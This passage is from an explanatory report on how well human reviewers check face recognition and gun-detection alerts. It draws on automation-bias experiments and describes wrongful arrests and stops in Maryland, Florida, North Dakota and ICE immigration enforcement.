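People searching for something that seldom appears tend to miss it, and this also happens when they compare faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only 10% were. Fewer than one in 200 London alerts was false in 2024–25, so an officer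 might approve hundreds before seeing a false one.

A police force that wants to catch wanted people has good reason to prefer reviewers who lean towards approval. If London's reviewers had been exactly as accurate as Howard and colleagues' volunteers without labels, they would have caught about eight of the ten false alerts that year, but they would also have dismissed about 620 of the 2,067 correct ones. Real officers would do better, because those volunteers were given deliberately difficult pairs. Leaning towards approval harms the few people whom the software misidentifies.

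Mueller and colleagues asked Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, first unaided and then with the output of a real face recognition system that made no errors on the set. Participants knew that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. They improved with its help, but nobody scored 100%, because everybody overruled it at least once. One group saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and drifted towards answering "match" within the first 40 pairs. Another group saw the similarity score and drifted much less, apparently because they took more care when the score was close to the threshold.

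People reject some of the machine's correct answers and accept some of its wrong ones. The most informative of the recent experiments also found this. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether 78 pairs of faces matched, with the pairs shown for two, five or ten seconds. After answering, they saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answer. People scored 65.3% alone and 78.9% with the system's help, which was still below the system's own score.

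Participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times, so its help was beneficial on average. But human review is meant to catch the system's mistakes, and when the system was wrong, participants became less accurate after seeing its answer. They were most easily swayed when unsure. In those cases, they switched from the right answer to the system's wrong one 33% of the time when their first answer had been a guess, compared with 7% when they had felt certain.

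It is less clear whether hurrying people makes them accept more errors. On pairs the system got wrong, seeing its verdict cut accuracy by 44% in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second one. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only two system errors in each condition, the experiment had little chance of detecting a real difference. Hurried participants did change their answers more often.

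In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him as the culprit, which suggests that a displayed score does not always mislead. In a second task, participants most often picked whichever candidate supposedly had a record of similar crimes.

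More worryingly, 110 of the 149 picked somebody in the task with scores, when the right answer was "none of them". That 74% is not an estimate for police staff, because the participants were online volunteers looking at one robber, and most of them did badly on an attention check. But background information can also mislead people who do this work. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that forensic decision-makers were less accurate when the context suggested the wrong answer, and that skill at recognising faces did not explain the effect.

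### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a system raises 100 false alerts. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets 10 through. If the people flagged are close lookalikes and the reviewer catches only half, 50 get through, so five times as many innocent people are stopped.

The obvious remedy is another reviewer. The number of false alerts that get past both is

100 × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the share that the first reviewer catches, and b is the share that the second catches of those the first has missed. If both are 50%, 25 alerts get through. But b is usually lower than the second reviewer's ordinary catch rate. If someone who knows that a colleague has already approved the match catches only 10% of what is left, 45 get through, and the second salary has bought five fewer mistakes.

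The 10% is invented, but there is evidence for both reasons why b would be low. One is that the earlier verdict influences the reviewer. Howard and colleagues' volunteers were swayed as much by labels they thought came from a human as by those from a computer, although more of them distrusted human judgement. In London, officers on the street had handheld devices meant as a further check on the control room. According to Fussey and Murray, the officers never rejected a decision to stop somebody, so the check caught none of the false alerts the control room had accepted. But they often overrode decisions to leave somebody alone, and some of those stops were mistakes.

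The other reason is that reviewers find the same faces difficult. Imagine that 50 of the 100 false alerts confuse a man with a woman, and the other 50 confuse people who look almost identical. Two reviewers who can't see each other's answers both catch all of the first 50 and none of the rest. Each has a catch rate of 50%, but the second reviewer adds nothing because both catch the same mistakes. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer removes one cause of shared error, but not this one.

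The Home Office says that two people check every possible match from the national database. This assurance is hard to evaluate without knowing what the second person sees and how often the two disagree.

People and software also share some difficulties, but fewer. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between human and machine ratings of likeness for photographs of the same person. The correlation seemed weaker for photographs of different people, though with 16 such pairs they couldn't be sure. Where their mistakes differ, a human can correct the software, provided he forms his opinion before he sees its answer.

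### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that they assume people can do this job, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption.

Some of the rules forbid decisions made solely by a machine, and an agency can satisfy these by having somebody click "approve". Others require that officials be free to overrule the system, but officials often do this badly. American judges, for example, frequently override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. The most demanding rules require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They typically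 require reviewers to understand the system and avoid relying on it too much. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

He argues that requiring human review can do harm if the review doesn't work, because it reassures legislators and the public that a faulty system is safe to use. It also makes the officer who approved the alert appear to be at fault when something goes wrong, rather than the managers who chose the software and decided how many seconds the officer would have to review it.

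The strength of this argument depends on whether the police would have used the system without a reviewer. If they would have, a reviewer who catches half of the 100 false alerts in the earlier example has prevented 50 wrongful stops. But if the promise of human review got the system approved, the reviewer has helped to cause the other 50. Green cannot show how often this happens, and it must vary from place to place.

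Much of his evidence also comes from tools that predict behaviour, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't check a prediction against what hasn't happened yet, but a face reviewer can compare the two pictures on the screen. Some errors are obvious, as when the London software matched people to someone of the wrong sex and officers rejected the alerts. Green himself mentions a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania whose mistakes staff often overrode. He would keep people in these decisions, but he wants agencies to show evidence that the review works before they adopt the system. For face recognition, that would mean testing the reviewers as carefully as the National Physical Laboratory tests the software.

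### Examiners with time, and judgements kept apart

Some reviewers would pass such a test. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports a difficult face-matching test in which three groups beat fingerprint examiners and students, although individuals varied widely. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) describes the three groups as examiners who write forensic reports for court, reviewers who make quicker decisions on matters such as visa applications, and "super-recognisers", who have a natural gift for faces.

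Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately, and the combined answers were more accurate than those of individuals. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. Combining separate judgments tends to cancel out the errors they don't share. By contrast, in the experiments where people saw the machine's verdict before deciding, it had already influenced their judgment, and the pair usually did worse than the software alone.

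Towler and colleagues found the same advantage in a professional test of 20 pairs of photographs. Each participant's score was the chance that they would rate a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing would give 50%. Novices, most of them Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces, scored 76.2%. Super-recognisers scored 88.0%, ten face recognition networks averaged 87.6%, and forensic examiners scored 91.0%. Laboratories that submitted a group decision scored 97.4%, although the researchers don't know how the groups reached their answers.

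The experts also made different kinds of mistakes. Super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person" and were sometimes extremely confident when wrong. The examiners never made a highly confident false match, and they called nearly 10% of the pairs inconclusive, an answer super-recognisers almost never gave. For someone checking alerts to prevent wrongful stops, the examiners' caution matters more than the super-recognisers' speed.

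The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes on each. That is feasible for a retrospective search in a serious case, but at 25,000 searches a month it would be expensive even with one candidate per search. It is impossible for a live alert about somebody walking towards a station exit. In an earlier test that Towler and colleagues cite, forensic examiners did better than students when they had 30 seconds to look at the faces, but not when they had two seconds.

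## How have false alerts led to arrests and armed stops?

A reviewer's correct decision doesn't prevent harm if the people about to act don't hear about it. In October 2025, reviewers for a Maryland school district cancelled a mistaken gun alert in about two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later, drew their guns and handcuffed a student who had been holding a crisp packet.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

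Baltimore County's schools have used Omnilert's gun-detection software since 2023. It searches images from 9,500 cameras, according to an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education that The Banner reported, though the district puts the number at "over 7,000". The district's safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and call the police. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

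On the evening of 20 October, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School with teammates after football practice. The district gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two of the district's safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
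- 7:23: The first patrol officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general found that somebody zooming in on a phone could easily miss the next text, which cancelled the alert. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

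One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the county police, so the force already had word that the alert was false when it sent officers. The software had produced an image for somebody to check, but the officers heard that a person had a weapon.

The student told WMAR-2 News that about eight police cars turned up and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). After officers had searched him and taken the handcuffs off, several of them gathered round the picture from the alert and decided that it looked more like a bag than a gun (WMAR-2 News, *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*).

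The police say their officers acted "appropriately and proportionally" on the information they had. The school superintendent said the program had done its job of raising an alert for people to check. She is right about the software and the reviewers, but the district had bought a way to decide when to send armed police to a school, and that decision process went wrong.

Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts that reviewers have handled since 2023 needed police. Some of the others may still have been correct, for example if a camera detected a police officer's own gun. A principal who sees an alert and no cancellation should still think there is probably no threat, but few principals would want to rely on that when there may be a gunman outside.

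Sending alerts to more people for information makes this worse, because each of them can restart a response that the reviewers have stopped. As an invented example, suppose each of the 15 recipients notices a cancellation 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them notice it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so at least one person would miss it more than half the time. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train them twice a year. The district says it gave in-person training before it switched the system on, but it had no attendance logs to show the investigators. It has accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators.

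The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. According to The Banner, the inspector general reached this finding because the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. That is weak evidence, because face recognition software doesn't take race as an input either, and the British national tool still made far more errors with Black volunteers. A better test would compare false alerts for students with lighter and darker skin, and a district with thousands of alerts should have enough data to try it. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no one can determine from a finding about the software.

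The company blamed the alert on the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image, but the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand.

### A "93% match" in Jacksonville Beach

The principal at Kenwood had minutes to act, but police in Florida had eight months between a face match and the arrest of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, and still got the wrong man. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, is suing on his behalf. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) is the fullest account of the case, but it gives only his side.

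Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. In the officer's two pictures, the man's face was blurry, turned partly away and partly in shadow.

The investigating officer sent pictures to neighbouring forces, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition. The sheriff's office has access to a Florida police database that held over 38.5 million mugshots and driving-licence photos in 2022. According to the investigating officer's notes, the sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Like the 0.96 in the ferry example, 93% is a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man in the picture. The ACLU believes the sergeant didn't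 explain this or say how many other candidates the search had returned.

Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. When the officer phoned him, Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. The ACLU says the officer never recorded the call in the case file.

The officer looked for more evidence, and in January 2024 a colleague showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The manager had been busy that night and hadn't followed what the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. That should have counted heavily against the man being Dillon, who lived 300 miles away.

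A search of number-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county from 1 to 3 November. This is fairly weak evidence of innocence, since he could have come in another car, but it was another fact that didn't fit the case against him. The man police were looking for had probably ordered through an app, because he collected food without ordering at the counter. The ACLU believes police never asked McDonald's for the order records, which might have given them his name.

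The warrant application in July 2024 included the 93% match and the manager's identification. It left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. On 26 August a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69, apparently a slip.)

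The police dispute that the software was the only reason for the arrest. They say two witnesses picked Dillon from similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The ACLU describes only one line-up. Jacksonville Beach police also said that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant.

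The agencies that ran and maintained the technology both say that someone else should have checked the result. The Sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant had supplied the match, said of any officer who brought him a face match as probable cause (the grounds American police need for an arrest): "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the Florida database, said its results are never "matches" and that the arrest was wrong.

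Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads" and required them to make their own identification. But the ACLU points out that the policy didn't explain how to do this. An officer could easily believe that showing the match to a witness was enough.

### Why a witness picks the same wrong face

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect mixed in with pictures of fillers, who are people known to be innocent. The fillers are included so that a witness who is guessing will probably pick one of them instead of the suspect. A witness choosing at random from six photographs will pick the suspect only one time in six.

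This works well if police suspect a man for reasons unrelated to his looks, such as his fingerprints on a stolen car, but badly after a face search. The software has picked a face that resembles the culprit from millions, and officers then choose fillers who resemble that candidate. The fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does, so even if he is innocent, he is probably the closest face in the line-up to the one the witness remembers. The ACLU says the witness's choice "merely repeats" the match rather than corroborating it.

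How much an identification is worth depends on how much likelier it is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent:

odds of guilt after = odds before × P(picked | guilty) / P(picked | innocent)

Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are even before the line-up, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the odds of guilt to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it raises the odds to 1.2 to 1, or 55%. If a second, equally accurate witness who hasn't spoken to the first also picks the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to 97% in the first case and 59% in the second.

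These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for face recognition line-ups in Florida. But they show why police can feel that a case has become much stronger when it has barely changed.

Line-ups had this problem before face recognition. If someone calls the police because a neighbour looks like the man on a wanted poster, the neighbour will also stand out in a line-up. But the caller knows perhaps a few hundred faces, while a face recognition search covers millions and will find a much closer lookalike.

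A witness can still reject the candidate, which is useful evidence in his favour, but a photograph of a face doesn't show differences in the rest of the body. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* mentions Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Detroit police no longer let officers seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar rule.

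### Two witnesses, two judges and the wrong man

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had stronger evidence against Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025 a man reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a Jacksonville car park. Officers had security footage of the car park and a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had used. Face recognition software returned Richardson as an "85% match".

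Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about something else, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away when the seller handed over the car. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

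The sheriff's office defended the arrest in a statement published in Action News Jax's *JSO*, saying that face recognition was only one of its tools. The buyer and the buyer's brother, who was at the sale, each picked Richardson from a line-up. One judge signed the warrant. A second judge also found probable cause after a full hearing, where Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again.

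That is a fair answer to the accusation that police arrested Richardson on a match alone, though his wife says an officer told her that the 85% was the reason for the charges. It does much less to show that the evidence was good. All three identifications came after the software had chosen Richardson because he resembled the seller. By the time of the hearing, the buyer had already picked out Richardson's photograph once, and Richardson was there as the defendant. Two judges had matching identifications from a victim and his brother, and either could easily have mistaken that agreement for independent confirmation.

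The timesheets were different because they did not depend on his face. Richardson says nobody contacted him before the arrest to ask where he had been.

In a third case involving the sheriff's office, a deputy arrested a 38-year-old father, whom the Florida Trib calls "Nick", for soliciting a child online. The deputy had relied on face recognition instead of fully investigating the crime, Webster-Bass (2026) reported in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*. The arrest cost Nick $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter, according to Payne (2026) in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived.

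Prosecutors keep a list of officers whose testimony they consider unreliable. They left the deputy off it, explaining that the list is generally for dishonesty or arrests, not mistakes. That may be fair to her, since Webster-Bass also accepts that she wasn't dishonest. But it means a defence lawyer who checks the list won't learn that an officer has trusted a false match before.

### Five months in jail after a match in North Dakota

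In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from bank accounts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police had security footage of her. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for her face with Clearview AI, whose database contains more than 60 billion images scraped from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The software returned a match to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, and West Fargo police passed the match to Fargo police as intelligence.

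A database that large almost certainly contains lookalikes. If its software were as accurate as London's live system, which makes one false match in about five billion comparisons, a single search would still produce around 12 false matches. This is only a rough guide, since Clearview uses different software and many of its images show the same people.

Fargo's police chief said that his own officers then took further steps "independent of AI". Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) describes one of them, in which a detective compared the footage with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and social media accounts. The detective used no software, but was still comparing her face with the culprit's, and knew that the computer had already picked her. A lookalike will usually pass such a check, and automation bias makes that more likely. No one from the Fargo force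 spoke to Lipps before her arrest.

US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after four children, she told WITN (*Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime*, 2026). She stayed in a Tennessee jail until the authorities moved her to North Dakota at the end of October. Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, which summarises other outlets' coverage, dates her first proper interview to 19 December and the end of the charges to 24 December. If those dates are right, the charges ended 163 days after her arrest and five days after the interview.

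Gall (2026), in *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*, reported that the grandmother's lawyer found bank records that cleared her by showing purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Police investigating a bank fraud could presumably have obtained the same records before seeking a warrant.

Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, reports that Fargo police have admitted "a few errors" and promised changes, but did not apologise directly. The chief also said that his department would not have allowed West Fargo's software to be used. A ban on buying a tool doesn't achieve much if detectives can act on a neighbour's results. Lipps has since sued, and her lawyers allege that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

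### How many such arrests are there?

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States in which police had relied on a false face match. Those arrested were the 14 people Yu and Wessler of the ACLU had listed that spring, plus Richardson. Adding "Nick" brings the total to at least 16. In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up.

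The ACLU represents several of these people. Police sometimes dispute how much the software contributed, as they do in Richardson's case. But the real number of cases is probably much higher, because a case gets onto the list only if somebody proves the arrest was wrong, finds out about the search and tells the public.

Proving a match false often takes luck. Richardson had timesheets and Lipps had bank records, but someone who spent that day at home alone might have had no evidence and might have accepted a plea bargain. Jacksonville detectives also arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015, over a $50 drug sale, after searching the Florida database with a poor photograph. He maintained that the match was false, but the ACLU says the court denied him the material he needed to challenge it. He isn't on the list, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he should be.

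Finding out about the search can be even harder. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the thief's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the thief as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Both the recognition and the first county's case came from the same software match, so neither was independent evidence. Police didn't mention the search when they asked the court for a warrant. Her case became public in April 2026, nearly five years after her arrest.

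For the 13 cases where the dates of arrest and publicity are both available, the median delay between them was 11 months, and the range was two months to nearly five years. At that pace, most of the wrongful arrests police made in 2026 would not be public yet.

The known cases are also concentrated in a few places, with three of the 16 from Detroit and three involving the Jacksonville sheriff's office. Those forces may be unusually careless, but more of their mistakes may also come to light because both cities have lawyers and reporters who know what to look for. Action News Jax had been covering Dillon's arrest for almost a year when it reported on Richardson's.

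Most of the people on the list are Black, which fits the higher false match rates that many tests have found for Black people. It could also reflect whom police search for and whose photographs are in the databases, and 16 cases are too few to separate these causes. The list also cannot show how risky a search is, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many lead to the right person.

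### Where the checks failed

The reviewers at Kenwood made the correct decision, but it didn't reach everyone who had received the alert, so more accurate reviewers would not have helped the student. In Jacksonville Beach, if the ACLU's account is right, the officer had good reasons to doubt the match but treated a lead as proof and kept those reasons from the judge. Fargo police also treated a lead as proof and locked up a woman for months before properly interviewing her.

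Richardson's case is more worrying in one respect, because the police did much of what their critics ask for. They looked for corroboration, found two witnesses and defended the evidence at a hearing. But the corroboration depended on the software's match, so the witnesses repeated its mistake and made the match look more certain.

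## Where has the human check been weakened?

Jacksonville Beach police at least had a written policy that treated a face match as a lead and required officers to make their own identification. US immigration officers have an app whose matches, according to one congressman, take precedence over a birth certificate. In New Orleans, alerts from private cameras went to officers' phones without the review by trained examiners that a city law required. A British company plans to alert police within four seconds when a serious offender walks into a shop. In each case, a person still decides how to act on the match but has less room to question it.

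### The immigration officers' app

In May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, began using Mobile Fortify, an app for operator-initiated facial recognition, like the phone searches by police in South Wales. According to the public *AI Use Case Inventory* of ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the app can also capture fingerprints without contact and photograph identity documents. The phone sends these to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, whose systems compare them with government records and return "possible matches" with personal details. According to the inventory, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the matching software, which CBP gets from the Japanese company NEC.

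According to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app shows an officer a person's name, date of birth, nationality and "alien number", and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. The records come from DHS, the State Department, the FBI and the states. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much larger number of images, perhaps because it counts more databases or several photographs of the same person.

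People can't refuse a scan by ICE's facial recognition app. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens, according to an internal document reported in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. It keeps even photographs that match nobody, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. British Immigration Enforcement, by contrast, deletes the personal data from a live alert within 24 hours.

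According to the same internal document, the app first compares the face with CBP's records. If it finds no match, the officer can take fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database. Fingerprints are better evidence, but this procedure uses them only when the face search finds no match. A false match therefore ends the process before the fingerprint check, the step most likely to expose the error.

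False matches are hard to avoid in a search this large. London's live system recently had about one false match in five billion comparisons. At that rate, scans of 200 million images each would produce one false match every 25 scans. The National Physical Laboratory measured a rate of one in 60 million at a lower threshold, which would mean about three false matches per scan. With 1.2 billion images, London's rate would produce about one every four scans, and the laboratory's rate would produce 20 per scan. These estimates are rough because the photographs differ and a scan may not cover every image. The number of false matches still depends heavily on the threshold, which the inventory doesn't give. People with no photograph in the databases are most at risk, because there is no true match to rank above a lookalike.

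### "Possible" or "definitive"?

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match in the app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Common Dreams, he said an officer can disregard proof of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app identifies someone as an alien. Thompson opposes the app and has introduced a bill to confine it to ports of entry. Later reports that ICE told lawmakers this seem to rely on his account, so they don't independently confirm it.

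Asked about its use of facial recognition, DHS said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* reports that DHS also told the Washington Post the app was subject to "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. Neither statement addresses what an officer should do when a match and a document disagree. The department's own inventory uses the phrase "possible matches", which is hard to reconcile with "definitive".

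An officer has some reason to doubt a birth certificate, because it has no photograph and anyone could be carrying it. If the certificate conflicts with a biometric match, a sensible officer would look for a third piece of evidence, such as fingerprints. An officer who ignores the certificate is treating the match as infallible, even though the match is less reliable.

Even a correct face match doesn't settle somebody's immigration status, because the record it leads to may be out of date. Somebody who came to the country on a visa and later became a citizen could be correctly matched to an old file.

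A 2023 DHS directive said that face recognition used for identification could not be the "sole basis" for enforcement action, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that wrote to the department with other organisations. EPIC also pointed out that CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match, as does airport security. In the letter, the groups asked whether the directive was still in force. WIRED later reported that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on facial recognition before it approved the app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

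The department's privacy officers agreed that the app needed a privacy impact assessment, but decided that existing ones were enough. EPIC objects that one of those covers people whom ICE is already investigating or trying to remove, while officers can point the app at anybody they meet. The objection seems right, because an officer who stops a stranger may have only the app's match to go on, whereas one checking whether a man is the suspect he came to arrest has other information to compare with it.

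### Two names for one woman

During an operation in late 2025, an officer photographed a woman whom an Oregon court calls M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second photograph returned a different person, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which draws on testimony from a CBP official, almost certainly describes the same woman and reports that both names were wrong.

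The officer was already unsure after the first result, and the second showed that at least one of them was wrong. If the app had returned the same wrong name twice, he could easily have taken that as confirmation.

He also worked under pressure to make arrests. Another ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A target like that could easily make an officer more willing to accept a doubtful match.

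On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction. He found that ICE had probably broken the law by arresting people in Oregon without warrants and without assessing whether each was likely to escape before officers could get one. Of the app, he wrote that an image search could not establish someone's identity, and that an identification would not be certain without fingerprints. The injunction applies to the arrests, and no court appears to have ruled on the app itself.

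This one documented failure is not enough to estimate the app's error rate. Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago, and there could have been a handful of other failures or thousands. Illinois also objects to the 15-year retention of citizens' data, which it describes as a de facto biometric registry of people inside the country, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

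The government was late with its own checks on the app Mobile Fortify. In January 2026, eight months after officers started using it, DHS's AI inventory still listed the app's pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". ICE had not finished an impact assessment, a fail-safe to limit serious harm or an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). White House rules told agencies to stop using any "high-impact" AI, a category that includes this app, if it lacked such safeguards by 3 April. DHS had generally filled in the inventory's missing sections by its July update, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), though that article doesn't cover Mobile Fortify. It quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology asking what had been happening to high-impact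 systems between April and July.

The department's inspector general may answer some of these questions. Cuffari (2026) told two senators that on 4 February his office had announced an audit of how DHS collects, manages, shares and secures biometric data in immigration enforcement. The audit could establish whether the agencies followed the law and their own policies, but its stated objective doesn't include checking how often matches are wrong or whether officers ever reject one.

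### When the phone gives the instruction

Local police have had versions of this technology too. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched an app called Mobile Identify for police who carry out immigration duties under agreements with ICE. After an officer scanned a face, the app displayed an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. CBP made the app available only until December, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' summary of Thompson's bill, the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*.

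A similar app, the Task Force Module, could reach many more officers. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports, from an internal document, that ICE plans to offer it to potentially more than 1,000 local agencies. Some local police already have access (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). The internal document seems to give a launch date of September 2025, so the rollout may already be past the planning stage.

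The module searches more than 250 million DHS and State Department records. It then shows the officer either the words "not detain or arrest under ICE jurisdiction" or a reference code for getting more information from ICE, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

An ICE officer who sees a name and date of birth can ask the person to confirm them. A local officer who sees only a reference code has nothing to compare with the person in front of him. He has to contact ICE to learn more, which adds a second reviewer, but if the ICE employee relies on the same match, the second check repeats the first. The local officer, who has the least information about the match, is the only one who can see the person's face and documents.

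Cox quotes Nathan Wessler of the ACLU, who says that local police are untrained for immigration decisions. A simple instruction is presumably meant to solve that problem, and a clear message like "not detain" may well prevent some bad arrests. But the instruction replaces the officer's judgement, even when the message is wrong.

### The private cameras of New Orleans

In *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, Lartey (2025) describes regulators as struggling to keep pace with police use of AI. In New Orleans, however, regulators had acted first, with a 2022 ordinance that let police use facial recognition to look for suspects in violent crimes but not for general surveillance. It also required police to send images to trained examiners at a state centre.

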